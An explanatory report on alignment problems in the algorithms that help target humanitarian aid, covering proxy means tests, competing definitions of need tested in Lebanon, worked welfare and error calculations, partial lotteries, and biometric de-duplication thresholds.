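# Alignment problems in AI systems that help allocate humanitarian aid

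## How humanitarian aid is rationed and where algorithms enter

Humanitarian aid is emergency help, mostly food, cash, shelter and health care, for people caught in war, disaster or epidemic. United Nations agencies, governments and charities deliver it, and they rarely have enough for everyone who needs it. They now use statistical models to help decide who receives it. Some models estimate how poor a household is, some search registers for people enrolled twice, and some forecast a drought early enough to release money before it arrives. An alignment problem in such a system is a gap between what it optimises and what the people it serves need or its overseers intend. Because of this gap, some families go without rations while less hungry neighbours receive them.

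### The shortage

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, is the world's largest humanitarian organisation. In an evaluation of how it selects recipients, WFP (2026) reported that more than 319 million people faced acute hunger in 2025 in the countries where it works, up from 135 million in 2019. The 2025 figure covers 67 countries. The yearly *Global Report on Food Crises* counts more narrowly. Its figure for 2025 was 266 million people in 47 countries, compared with 296 million in 53 countries in 2024, according to the Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service.

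That fall is largely an artefact of missing data. Eighteen countries and territories had no comparable data for 2025, according to *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*, a release from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and its partners. Three of them, Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and the Republic of Congo, had accounted for more than 27 million acutely hungry people in 2024. People dropped out of the total because nobody had measured them properly, and a model that learns from such data can overlook them too.

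Humanitarian funding, by contrast, fell by half in 2025, according to WFP's evaluation, which used data from October of that year. Devex, a news outlet that covers aid, reported UN figures of $20.5 billion received in 2025, down from $37 billion in 2024 and $43.3 billion in 2022. Other estimates are smaller: Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026) gives a 20% drop in international humanitarian funding, and WFP's management plan for 2027–2029 cites a 35.8% drop in humanitarian assistance within official development aid. Timing probably explains part of the difference. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, took its figures from a live database on 20 November 2025 and noted in *Under fire and under pressure* that they would keep changing as reports came in. "Halved" is therefore best read as an early estimate. The largest single cause was clearly the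 drop in United States funding for the UN's appeal, from $11 billion in 2024 to $2.5 billion.

An appeal is a costed plan that the UN puts to donors, who choose how much of it to fund. The 2027 appeal is for $37 billion. OCHA estimates that 234 million people need emergency assistance, and the plan covers 148 million of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). During 2026, aid reached 95 million people, while 31 million with severe needs received nothing, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). WFP plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, 12 million fewer than in 2026, at a cost of $12.15 billion, according to a WFP article carried by allAfrica (2026). The agency's management plan projects contributions of about $6.3 billion a year, roughly half that cost.

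### Targeting and prioritisation

Aid agencies distinguish between targeting and prioritisation. Targeting means selecting the communities, households or people who qualify for assistance. Prioritisation means deciding which of them get help when money runs short.

At its launch, the UN's appeal for 2026, OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), counted 239 million people in need. It targeted 135 million of them, at a cost of $33 billion, and prioritized 87 million of those, at $23 billion. The 48 million people left off the priority list had also qualified for aid. By 24 June 2026, donors had supplied about 30% of the full request, according to a Norwegian Refugee Council statement in DevelopmentAid's *Alarming lack of funding for lifesaving aid in 2026* (2026). That was less than half the amount needed for the priority list alone.

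Prioritisation is harder for an algorithm than telling destitute families from comfortable ones, which takes little precision. When an agency can help only some of the destitute, it has to rank families who all go hungry and who look much alike on a questionnaire, so small errors in a score determine who receives aid. Some WFP offices have adopted "hyper-prioritization", WFP's term for helping only the most vulnerable among the food-insecure.

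An agency can also save money without ranking anybody, by shrinking the ration or providing it for fewer months. WFP has generally done this, either instead of cutting the number of recipients or as well. It found that this spread aid too thinly, with more than 90% of its unconditional food rations failing to meet nutritional needs in 2023 and 80% in 2024. Its strategic plan for 2026–2029 now aims to give better assistance to fewer people. That is a defensible choice, but it makes the method of selecting those people more important.

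### From the register to the complaints desk

Getting cash to a family in a crisis requires six decisions: whom to register, which places to serve, how to rank households, where to set the cutoff, how to pay, and what to do when somebody objects. Computation plays a different part in each.

Registration produces the list of people that every later step relies on. WFP compiles some lists itself and gets others from UNHCR, for refugees, or from governments, for people displaced within their own country. WFP's *Targeting in emergencies* (2024), which summarizes 23 evaluations, notes that the lists it gets from others are not always up to date. The algorithm typically used at this stage is de-duplication software, which compares names, birth dates or fingerprints and flags pairs of records that appear to belong to the same person. WFP makes limited use of it because its offices do not consistently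 register people digitally and its data systems are poorly connected.

Agencies then choose places, usually with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which grades areas from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (catastrophe or famine). Analysts weigh many kinds of evidence and agree on the grade by consensus, so no single model produces it. WFP commonly works in areas at phase 3 or above and, when it has to cut further, limits aid to phases 4 and 5. Because one grade covers a whole area, this method misses hungry households whose neighbours are mostly coping. Agencies also use forecasting models to release money before a drought or flood. They arrange the finance in advance and agree on a trigger, the forecast threshold at which the money is released. WFP credits such tools with financial protection for 5.7 million people across 40 countries in 2026.

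WFP's most common method for selecting households within a chosen place is community-based targeting, which uses no algorithm. Local people help decide who is most vulnerable, often through a committee or a public meeting. Residents tend to accept the results more readily than those of other methods, though powerful families can skew them and stigmatised people can lose out. The next most common method is categorical targeting, which selects households by membership of listed groups, such as refugees or households with a disabled member, or by how many listed vulnerability criteria they meet. Counting criteria is already a simple scoring rule. Data-driven methods go further and compute a score from survey or census data. WFP increasingly mixes these approaches, for instance by asking a community to check a list generated with a formula.

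The best-known data-driven method is the proxy means test (PMT), a formula that estimates a household's welfare from traits that are easier to observe than income. Analysts survey a sample of households and record each one's traits and spending. They then fit a regression, an equation that weights the traits so that its predictions are as close as possible to recorded spending. A metal roof or an extra year of schooling may raise the prediction, for example, while each extra child lowers it. For all other households, interviewers collect only the traits, and the agency ranks the households by the spending the equation predicts. PMTs came to refugee aid from poverty-reduction programmes. The CALP Network's *Review of Targeting of Cash and Food Assistance for Syrian Refugees* recounts how the World Bank guided UNHCR through the method for Syrian refugees in 2013 and 2014. Until then, UNHCR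 had selected people on protection criteria, and some in the agency worried that a poverty score would push those criteria aside.

An agency usually sets the cut-off, the score or rank at which assistance stops, by dividing its budget by the size of a grant and counting that far down the list. Often it decides how many people to help much earlier, when it chooses where to work and before anyone has ranked households. By the time of the ranking, it has set budgets, bought food and signed contracts with partners, so the number is difficult to change.

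Payment follows fixed rules, mainly a check that the person collecting is the person on the list. Software sometimes also flags odd transactions. Complaints go to hotlines, help desks and committees, where people rather than software do most of the work. A family may well convince them that its score was wrong and still get nothing, because the agency has set aside little or no money for successful appeals.

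Many of these systems are regression formulas or scoring rules that a person could calculate by hand. Machine learning, which finds patterns in data such as phone records or satellite images, is a newer addition. Generative AI, which can write text, is newer still, and its most obvious uses are in language tasks such as translating interviews or sorting complaints. WFP's management plan lists predictive analytics among the investments that can support better targeting, so the newer methods are likely to spread. Whether a method is new matters less for alignment than one might expect, because an agency can aim a ten-question formula at the wrong quantity as easily as a neural network, though the formula is easier to inspect.

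### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose a district has 1,000 households. An agency wants to help the poorest 300 and has money for exactly 300 grants. It scores every household and pays the 300 with the lowest scores. A careful survey later finds that 160 of the grants went to households among the poorest 300.

Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive aid but do not. Here it is 47%, because 140 of the 300 poorest households got nothing. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who should not be on the list. It is also 47%, because 140 of the 300 grants went to households outside the poorest 300.

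The two figures match because the number of grants equals the number of poor households. If *P* is the number of poor households, *G* the number of grants and *H* the number of grants that reach the poor, then exclusion error is (*P* − *H*)/*P* and inclusion error is (*G* − *H*)/*G*. These are equal when *G* = *P*, because each grant that goes to a better-off household leaves one poor household without a grant.

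With any other budget, the two error rates can differ. If the agency can afford only 200 grants, even a flawless ranking leaves out 100 of the 300 poorest households, an exclusion error of 33% with no inclusion error. If it can afford 1,000, it can give blanket assistance, the same aid for everyone in a place or group, and exclusion error drops to zero while inclusion error rises to 70%. Without the number of grants, readers therefore can't tell how much of an exclusion error is due to the ranking and how much to the budget. As a baseline, choosing 300 households at random would reach about 90 of the poorest, an error of 70%. A score with an error of 47% is much better than that but still misses nearly half the households it is meant to help.

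Real programmes seldom have such numbers. In the evaluations that WFP summarised, exclusion errors were very common, but monitoring was too weak to measure them. The causes included crude selection methods, slow registration, lists that were out of date because people had moved, and families whom staff or technology could not reach. Inclusion errors came from local power relations, imprecise government systems and agencies unknowingly helping the same household.

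### What alignment means here

In AI research, alignment is the task of making a system pursue the goals its designers intended. Those goals are harder to define in humanitarian aid because several parties have their own intentions. Donors earmark money for particular uses, host governments take positions on who may receive help, agencies have mandates, and people seeking aid have their own views of who is worst off. A system that serves one of these parties well can still fail another.

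The gap can arise in four ways. First, an agency may choose the wrong objective. If it targets aid using a formula that predicts households' usual spending, it will miss a family with a solid house and a failed harvest, even if the formula is accurate. People also set themselves the wrong objectives. WFP long treated the number of people assisted as its key measure of success, which one would expect to lead to thin rations.

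Even when the objective is sound, the proxy for it may be poor. If every family in a camp lives in the same kind of tent, for example, questions about housing can't distinguish between families, and the formula has to rely on the remaining traits.

Conditions can also change after analysts calculate the weights. Prices may double, a front line may move, or remittances may stop, but this year's rations still depend on weights that described last year's poverty.

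People also adapt to the rule. Once families learn that owning a motorbike disqualifies them from the grant, some will sell or hide theirs, and ownership will no longer predict what it did in the survey.

A hungry family can fall below the cut-off without any of these faults, because the money ran out or because a committee chairman put his cousins on the list. WFP concluded that how staff and partners carry out a method often matters more than which method they pick, so a better algorithm would leave many of the errors in place. A fair test is whether the family would still have gone without aid if everyone had followed the procedure and there had been enough money for all the people the programme meant to reach. If so, the fault lies in what the system was optimising or in how it measured it.

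## Deciding what the system should count as need

Before an agency can train a model to find needy households, somebody has to decide which survey answer stands for need. That answer becomes the target variable, which the model learns to predict. A proxy means test usually predicts household spending, but analysts could use the same regression and household traits to predict a hunger score or a count of unmet needs. Accuracy statistics can't show whether they chose the right target, because they only measure how close the predictions are to the chosen one. The choice is a value judgement about which hardships matter most. Altındağ, Balcıoğlu and colleagues (2022), in *Poverty measurement and the targeting of social protection programs*, point out that every anti-poverty programme chooses whom to serve when it defines who the poor are, whatever method it then uses to find them.

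### Three measures and three households

To measure household spending, interviewers ask what a family spent on food, rent, medicine and other items, add up the answers and divide by the number of people. Agencies then compare the result with a poverty line. In Lebanon, a working group of 17 agencies listed what a refugee family of five needed to survive for a month and priced the list in 2014 at $435, or $87 per person. They called this the survival minimum expenditure basket. It included debt repayments but left out health and education. *Minimum Expenditure Basket for Syrian Refugees in Lebanon* (Hohfeld, Papavero and colleagues, 2020) later found that poor households spent money on both.

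Measuring need by spending per person favours large families. Eight people can share one stove and one roof, so a family's needs grow more slowly than its headcount, and Hohfeld and colleagues warn that large households will count as poor "by construction". The measure disadvantages families who pay city rents, since rent raises their spending without feeding them. A family that borrows to buy food also spends more than one that goes without, so it looks better off.

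The Food Consumption Score is based on what a household eats, not on how much money it has. Interviewers ask on how many of the past seven days the household ate each of eight kinds of food. They multiply the number of days for each kind by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights are 4 for meat, fish or eggs; 4 for dairy; 3 for pulses; 2 for staples such as bread; 1 each for vegetables and fruit; and 0.5 each for oil and sugar. A household that eats all eight kinds every day scores 112. In Lebanon, agencies treat a score of 42 or less as inadequate.

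This score favours households with monotonous diets, whatever they spend. It counts the days on which a food is eaten, not the amount, so a spoonful of lentils raises the score as much as a bowlful. Aid also affects the score, so a family that eats well because of its ration will score like a family that doesn't need one. An agency that re-ranks households on the score each year could therefore cut families off because their rations had improved their diets.

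WFP's combined indicator, the Consolidated Approach for Reporting Indicators of Food Security (CARI), mixes current diet with signs of strain. Analysts give each household three grades from 1 (secure) to 4 (severely insecure). The grade *F* describes food consumption and comes mainly from the Food Consumption Score. The grade *E* describes economic vulnerability, often through the share of spending that goes on food. The grade *L* describes what the family has done to get by, from borrowing money to begging. The overall result, rounded to a whole number, is

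CARI = ½*F* + ¼*E* + ¼*L*

CARI favours families who still eat something but are using up their livelihoods to do so. Because CARI averages its indicators, a very hungry household with no other sign of distress can end up in the middle of the scale.

Suppose an agency has one grant to give and three candidate households. A family of eight lives rent-free on a farm, has milk and vegetables every day, and spends $240 a month, 60% of it on food. A couple renting a room in a city spends $200 a month, mostly on rent, and lives on bread, oil and sweet tea, with beans once a week and vegetables twice. A family of four spends $200 a month, 80% of it on food, and has started begging.

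| Household | Monthly spending per person | Food Consumption Score | CARI grades (*F*, *E*, *L*) | CARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm family of eight | **$30** | 77 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.25, rounded to 1 |
| City couple | $100 | **26** | 4, 1, 1 | 2.5, rounded to 3 |
| Family of four | $50 | 35 | 3, 4, 4 | **3.5, rounded to 4** |

An agency that ranks households by spending gives the grant to the farm family. One that ranks by the Food Consumption Score gives it to the couple, and one that ranks by CARI gives it to the family that begs. The measurements are all correct, so better data or a better model would not settle the disagreement. Most people would probably not choose the farm family, yet spending per person is the standard target for a PMT.

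### What happened when Lebanon varied the measure

An experiment in Lebanon in 2021–22 tested different definitions of need on a real caseload. UNHCR and WFP distributed cash in two steps among the country's Syrian refugees, who numbered about 1.5 million and lived outside camps. The agencies first gave each of 26 districts a share of the money. They then ranked the households in each district using a proxy means test (PMT) that predicted spending per person, and paid from the poorest upwards until the district's share ran out. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024) describes what happened when the agencies varied the district shares and left the household ranking unchanged.

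The agencies assigned every potentially eligible household at random to one of four groups, each with more than $65 million to distribute. In every group, a district's share of the money matched its share of the country's poor, but the definition of "poor" differed:

- monetary poverty, meaning spending below the survival basket
- food insecurity, meaning a score of at least 18 out of 56 on the reduced Coping Strategies Index, which records how often a family has resorted to measures such as skipping meals in the past week
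- poor food consumption, meaning a Food Consumption Score of 42 or less
- multidimensional deprivation, meaning a score of at least 0.33 out of 1 on an index covering food, health, education, shelter, water and sanitation, and safety.

The stakes for a family were high. A household of five in the top tier received about $153 a month, while the median refugee household of that size spent $90.

The definitions diverge widely in Zahle, a farming district in the Bekaa Valley. The district had 15.6% of the refugees who were poor by spending but only 4.9% of those who were food-insecure, because refugees there pay little or no rent and food grows nearby. So a Zahle family near the cut-off could receive a larger grant in the monetary-poverty group than an identical family in the food-insecurity group. Across the country, about 35% of households would have received a different amount under at least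 one of the other rules.

The rules also favoured different kinds of family. Among households whose aid depended on the rule, those that gained from the monetary-poverty rule had 4.9 members on average, and women headed 28% of them. Those that gained from the food-insecurity rule had 3.7 members on average, and women headed 16% of them. This second group had more working-age men but fewer friends and neighbours to borrow from. An agency official who picked a rule on technical grounds would also have been choosing between these groups, perhaps without knowing it.

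When interviewers returned in June and July 2022, about eight months after the first payments, refugees were not measurably less poor under any other rule than under the monetary-poverty rule. The sample was large enough to exclude differences of more than 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect, on most measures. But among families whose aid depended on the rule, an extra million Lebanese pounds a month (about $66) improved the four poverty measures by 0.02 to 0.21 standard deviations. Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

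When families were chosen by food insecurity, about 59% of those who received the largest package had been food-insecure beforehand, compared with 46% when they were chosen by monetary poverty. But the extra cash did little for the diets of the families that the food-insecurity rule favoured. Group discussions with 114 recipients suggested that this was because these families had the heaviest debts and high medical costs, and used much of the money to pay them.

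The results were similar except for schooling. Among families whose aid depended on the rule, those in the food-insecurity group were nine percentage points more likely than those in the monetary-poverty group to have a child aged 7 to 15 out of school. Fuel subsidies ended during the year and petrol prices jumped, so parents in remote areas needed cash to get their children to school. City parents faced full classrooms and paperwork, which cash could not fix. Nobody could have planned for this when the agencies set the rules.

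The experiment probably understates how much the target variable matters. All four groups used the same spending formula to rank households within districts, and an agency that retrained the formula on hunger would change the ranking of many more families. About 85% of the refugees also started below the survival line, so almost any selection would have reached poor people. Still, because average outcomes were similar, an agency in this position has to justify its choice of measure by explaining why it prefers one group of poor families to another, rather than by saying that the measure works best.

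### The most deprived or those who would gain most

Every measure so far ranks families by how badly off they are without help. An agency could instead rank them by how much they would gain from help. Hospitals face the same choice when they decide whether to treat the sickest patients first or those most likely to recover. If every family gained equally from a grant, an agency could look for the poorest. When gains differ, the poorest families may not be the ones who would gain the most.

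Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured the conflict between targeting deprivation and targeting impact in rural western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a cash-aid charity, had given about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households in villages with and without grants. From 16 traits of the kind a PMT uses, such as household size and major assets, they predicted how much each household would consume per person without the grant and how much the grant would raise its total consumption. They used a machine-learning method designed to find differences in how people respond to a treatment, and predicted each household's results with a model trained on other households.

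They then compared the half of the sample with the lowest predicted consumption to the half with the largest predicted gains, though some households were in both. Without the grant, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person, but the grant's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that stood to gain most. Household size mattered more than any other trait, since larger households gained more from the money and were also less deprived without it. Households headed by the young or the old were more likely to be among the deprived, and those headed by middle-aged adults among the big gainers.

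In the 2022 version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues concluded that targeting on deprivation alone was generally unattractive, even for a planner who strongly favoured redistribution. The published version (2025) makes an exception for a planner whose preferences are "extremely redistributive". Humanitarian agencies arguably have such preferences. The principle of humanity commits them to relieving suffering wherever they find it, and few aid workers would deny aid to a starving widow because her neighbour could do more with the money.

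There are other reasons not to apply the Kenyan result directly to an emergency. The grants were large and came in three payments during a period of peace and economic growth, so families could invest them. A displaced family living on a monthly food voucher has much less opportunity to invest. On an index of food security, the more deprived households even seemed to gain more. However, Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to how the index treats household size, and they found the usual trade-off in total food consumption. The result fits longer-term livelihood programmes better. WFP already considers people's capacity to work when selecting households for some of these programmes, and it acknowledges that the physical work may exclude some of the most vulnerable.

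An agency would also need to know who gains most, which it seldom does. The Kenyan researchers used a large randomised trial to find out. In Lebanon, Altındağ and colleagues found that effects varied widely between districts, from slightly negative to half a standard deviation or more, but that the data agencies normally hold were of limited use for predicting where cash would work best. Most demographic traits helped little. Ranking refugees by expected benefit would therefore often involve guesswork. Poverty is hard to define, but it is easier to estimate than expected benefit.

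### How accurate targeting has to be

Economists weigh deprivation against gains with a welfare function, which converts each person's consumption *c* into a value and adds up the values. A common form assumes constant relative risk aversion:

*W*(*c*) = *c*^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or ln *c* when ρ = 1

The number ρ sets how much extra weight the poor receive. At ρ = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. At ρ = 1, the logarithmic case, a dollar is worth twice as much to a person who consumes 20 as to a person who consumes 40. At ρ = 2, it is worth four times as much. The planner has to choose ρ, because no dataset contains the right value.

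Take two people who consume 20 and 40, and an agency with 10 units of aid. In the logarithmic case, total welfare under three possible outcomes is:

- all 10 to the poorer person: ln 30 + ln 40 = ln 1,200 ≈ 7.090
- 5 to each: ln 25 + ln 45 = ln 1,125 ≈ 7.026
- all 10 to the richer person, by mistake: ln 20 + ln 50 = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.908

Targeting is best if the agency identifies the poorer person correctly, but a mistake costs more than a success gains. If *p* is the chance of getting it right, targeting beats the equal split when

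*p* ln 1,200 + (1 − *p*) ln 1,000 > ln 1,125

which gives *p* > ln 1.125 / ln 1.2 ≈ 0.646. The agency has to be right about 65% of the time. A coin toss, at 50%, would do worse than sharing the aid equally.

Caring more about the poor does not lower the accuracy the agency needs. At ρ = 2 it has to be right 67% of the time, because giving more weight to the poorer person also makes it worse to miss them.

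The gap between the two people's consumption matters far more. If they consume 20 and 25, giving everything to the poorer one leaves them with 30 and 25, while an equal split leaves them with 25 and 30. Total welfare is the same, so even flawless targeting gains nothing. An agency choosing among families who are all destitute is in a similar position. If the two people consume 20 and 80, targeting beats an equal split even if it identifies the poorer one only 58% of the time.

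Targeting also costs money. If surveys and data work use up one of the 10 units, the agency has only 9 to give, and the break-even accuracy in the original example rises from 65% to 82%. WFP reports that its move towards selecting households by vulnerability raises costs, and that it lacks systematic evidence on which methods are worth the expense.

These sums favour blanket assistance where people are about equally poor or the data are bad, and targeting where differences are wide and cheap to observe. They also assume that half a grant does a useful amount of good, which may not hold for food. Under WFP guidance, country offices should avoid rations below 70% of daily nutritional requirements, after allowing for what families can provide for themselves. Suppose an office has enough food for 1,000 full rations and 2,000 families who can provide nothing for themselves. Sharing the food equally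 would give each family 50% of its requirements. Giving each family 70% would feed 1,428 families and leave out 572.

WFP has usually favoured giving smaller rations to more people. Its evaluators doubted that these rations, most of them nutritionally inadequate even in 2024, could realistically improve food security. The 70% floor is a reasonable protection against rations too small to make much difference, but rations below it can still help, since a child on 60% of requirements is better fed than a child on nothing. When WFP gives full rations to fewer people, many of them share with relatives and others, which partly undoes the agency's decision to concentrate the food.

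### Drawing lots near the cut-off

If an agency can't split its grants or tell which families near the cut-off need them most, it could draw lots. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend this with an idea from the philosopher John Broome. People have a claim to a good when fairness requires that they be given it, and they still have that claim when somebody else's is slightly stronger. If there are 300 grants, a strict ranking gives the 301st family no chance of getting one, even if its need is almost identical to that of the 300th. A weighted lottery gives everyone with a claim some chance, and gives people with stronger claims a better chance.

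A lottery open to everybody can produce absurd results. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if a person with a trivial need won and a person with a desperate need lost. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. An agency with 300 grants would give 150 to the households with the greatest estimated need. It would then draw lots for the other 150 among the next 300 households, giving better odds to those that seem worse off.

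One test of this kind of partial lottery used Swiss data on unemployed people to find those who would stay out of work for at least a year. Selecting the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk gave a success rate of only 63.3%. The partial lottery reduced this rate by just 0.8%, because the predictions near the cut-off carried little information. An aid score might behave the same way, but nobody should assume so without checking the agency's own data.

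Partial lotteries have a further benefit when several organisations rely on similar scores, because a family that one formula misjudges may otherwise lose food, cash and shelter together. This is a real danger in refugee aid, where agencies often share a register and sometimes a formula. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two organisations making decisions, the share of people whom every organisation rejected fell by more than 20% under a partial lottery that lowered expected accuracy by 2%.

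In the welfare example, a coin toss for all 10 units was worse than an equal split, so drawing lots makes sense only where halving the grant would ruin it. Refugees may also dislike lotteries. Airbel Impact Lab's *Community Consultation on Multi-Purpose Cash Assistance Targeting* found that Syrian refugees in Lebanon perceived selection as random, although it was not, and some believed that families with a steady income were receiving cash while needier ones were not. A public draw among families whom the agency admits it can't tell apart would at least reveal the randomness that a precise-looking score hides. It would also create a fair comparison between winners and losers, which the agency could use to learn who benefits.

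### Whose objective wins

Agencies rarely choose their objective freely, as WFP acknowledges about its own decisions. A donor who reserves money for one region settles part of the objective before any analysis begins, and a host government can narrow the choice further.

Lebanon's poverty line shows how local politics can enter a formula. In 2016 the agencies' working group updated the survival basket using current prices, which raised it by 34%, to about $117 per person. According to Hohfeld and colleagues, the organisations involved did not adopt the new figure because it seemed too high compared with Lebanese poverty lines and minimum wages. They kept using the 2014 line to decide who was poor enough to qualify. There was a case for this, since aid that lifts refugees above their poor Lebanese neighbours can breed resentment. But that is a judgement about relations between two communities,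 and anyone who saw only the number in the model would think it measured what refugees need.

Hohfeld and colleagues later found that the total of the old basket roughly matched what refugees spent in 2017 and 2018. This is weaker support than it seems, because people who can't afford medicine don't buy it, so a line based on what poor people spend can leave out things they need.

Agencies also have their own incentives. WFP, for example, tends to judge itself by the number of people it assists, which encourages it to spread rations thinly. It has now begun to report on the nutritional adequacy of its aid as well, which should weaken that incentive.

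Recipients have had the least influence over the objective. The refugees whom Airbel Impact Lab consulted described vulnerability as something that changes over time and depends on debt, shelter, skills, household make-up and members with special needs, among other things. Some of these appear in targeting formulas, but only as predictors of the target. If the target is spending per person, a family's debts count only as far as they help to predict its spending, however much hardship they cause. Asking a community to check a finished list does not change this, because the agency has already decided what the list should measure.

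Since official statements of purpose can be vague, it helps to work out an objective from what a programme does. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for this. Suppose a programme pays a family whose consumption will rise by 5 and passes over one whose consumption will rise by 15. If consumption gains are all that matters, the ranking makes sense only if the programme values each unit of gain for the first family at least three times as highly. The general form for the value of helping household *i* is

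Δ*S*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (Σⱼ *b*ⱼ Δ*v*ᵢⱼ + *a*)

Here Δ*v*ᵢⱼ is the effect of aid on outcome *j*, such as health or schooling, for household *i*, and *b*ⱼ is the value placed on that outcome. The term *a* is a fixed value for being helped at all, and *w*ᵢ is the welfare weight, the importance attached to that kind of household. The researchers first estimate the effects, usually from a randomised trial, then search for the weights and values that best explain how the programme ranked households.

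Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a large Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families. Indigenous households were more likely to qualify, but they also gained much more from the programme. After accounting for those gains, the ranking implied no extra weight on indigenous households and, if anything, a lower one. It did imply extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households, in line with the preferences Mexican residents expressed in a 2023 survey. The programme's implied values for consumption, health and schooling also differed from those of the families themselves.

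The choice of outcome would have changed which households should have come first. A planner should have prioritised richer households if they cared only about schooling, and indigenous households if they cared only about consumption.

The inferred weights are those under which the ranking would make sense, though nobody may have actually held them. A badly fitted formula can imply a preference that no official would defend, which is a good reason to calculate the implied weights. Aid agencies could use the method to compare the values implied by a formula in use with the values they profess. They would need estimates of how much different kinds of household benefit, and the Lebanese results suggest that these are hard to get without an experiment.

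## Registering people and finding duplicate records

Registration partly determines who receives aid before any scores are calculated, because an agency can only rank the need of people on its list. Even an agency that chooses its target variable carefully may give nothing to a family that never registered or whose record staff have frozen as a suspected duplicate.

The earlier district has 1,000 households, of which 300 are poor, and 300 grants. If 30 of the poor households never registered, even a flawless ranking leaves them out, and exclusion error can't fall below 10%. Analysts who test the ranking on a sample from the register won't notice the omission, because the sample lacks those households too. If 15 households have registered twice and collect two grants each, 15 other households get none. De-duplication can recover those 15 grants, but it doesn't add the 30 missing households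 to the register.

Some families are missing from the register because they live too far away or arrived too late, and others because a government doesn't want to count them. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2018) reported that the country's Refugee Affairs Secretariat had stopped registering new arrivals at Dadaab, a complex of refugee camps near the Somali border, despite a court order from the previous year. This put Somali refugees at risk of starvation, although nobody had judged them less needy than the people already in the camps.

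### From fingerprint to ration

Biometrics are measurements of the body that identify a person. UNHCR says it now uses them in registration in more than 90 of its country operations. Its main tool since 2015 has been the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS). WFP has its own platform, SCOPE, which can also store fingerprints. Both systems follow much the same steps.

For BIMS, staff first scan ten fingers and both irises and photograph the face. Small children are an exception because their fingerprints are hard to read.

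Software converts each image into a template, a compact numerical description of its features. For a fingerprint, these might be the points where ridges end or fork. Newer software, especially for faces, often uses a neural network to produce the template. Two scans of one finger never give identical templates, since the finger may be dry, dirty or at a different angle. The software therefore calculates how similar two templates are instead of looking for an exact match.

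The system then compares the newcomer's templates with all those in the register. BIMS has a central database, so the search can cover every UNHCR site that uses it, as UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* explains. The search should therefore find a refugee who has already registered in another country.

The agency sets a match threshold, the similarity score above which the software flags two records as belonging to the same person. The software makes a false match when it treats two different people as one, and a false non-match when it fails to link two scans of the same person.

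A human reviewer should then check any record flagged as a possible duplicate, and can compare photographs, names, ages and family members. Accenture (2016), which customised BIMS for UNHCR, listed resolving such cases among the system's functions. Software cannot decide whether the person should receive food during the review, so the agency has to make that decision as well.

The check at a food or cash distribution is simpler. The recipient presents two fingers, two eyes or one of each, and the software compares them with that person's record. Identity checks took five seconds on average when UNHCR introduced the system in Thailand in 2015. That is faster than searching through paper cards, though it covers only the matching, not the time spent queuing.

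UNHCR's guidance states that registered individuals "can no longer be lost or registered multiple times". That would be true only if the software never missed a match or matched two different people, and staff captured everybody's biometrics.

### One false match in a billion

Suppose a register holds 5 million people, 100,000 new arrivals enrol, and the false-match rate is one in a billion per comparison. The expected number of false alarms is the number of comparisons multiplied by that rate:

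5,000,000 × 100,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 500

Each comparison is almost certain to be right, but the software makes 5 million of them for each newcomer, so about one newcomer in 200 will wrongly match a stranger's record. If the register doubles in size, that risk doubles too, even though the software is just as accurate.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many real duplicates there are. When Uganda checked its refugees in 2018, officials found that 9,481 out of 1,444,856, or about 0.66%, had registered more than once. At that rate, 656 of the 100,000 newcomers would be duplicates. If the software misses 2% of them, it catches 643. Reviewers then face 1,143 flags, of which 500, or 44%, concern people who registered only once, so a reviewer who assumes the software is nearly always right will misjudge almost half of the flagged cases.

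Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more duplicates. The error rates below are invented to show the trade-off for the same 100,000 newcomers.

| Threshold | False matches per comparison | Share of duplicates missed | False alarms | Duplicates caught | Duplicates missed | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 5,000 | 649 | 7 | 89% |
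| Medium | 1 in 1 billion | 2% | 500 | 643 | 13 | 44% |
| High | 1 in 10 billion | 4% | 50 | 630 | 26 | 7% |

The high threshold wrongly flags 450 fewer people than the medium one but misses 13 more duplicates. An agency should therefore move from medium to high unless it thinks missing a duplicate is about 35 times as bad as wrongly flagging a person. An agency that cares only about fraud would choose the low threshold, which catches six more duplicates than the medium one but produces 4,500 more false alarms.

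The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agency does during the review. At the medium threshold, an agency that keeps feeding everyone until the review ends gives 643 people an extra ration for a few weeks. If it suspends everyone, 500 people with a valid claim go without. If it freezes a whole family's record when one member triggers an alarm, 2,500 people go without, assuming a typical family of five. Extra rations cost money, but later rations can't make up for the weeks a family went hungry, so the sensible default is to keep providing food until a person has confirmed the match.

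Agencies can reduce false matches by requiring more than one part of the body to match. If fingerprints match falsely once in 100,000 comparisons and irises once in 10,000, and the errors are independent, both will match falsely only once in a billion. But if the software misses 1% of true matches on each, requiring both raises the misses to about 2%. According to UNHCR's newer guidance, collecting both also lets more people enrol. Manual labour wears down fingerprints, for example, but a farmer whose fingers no longer scan well may still have readable irises.

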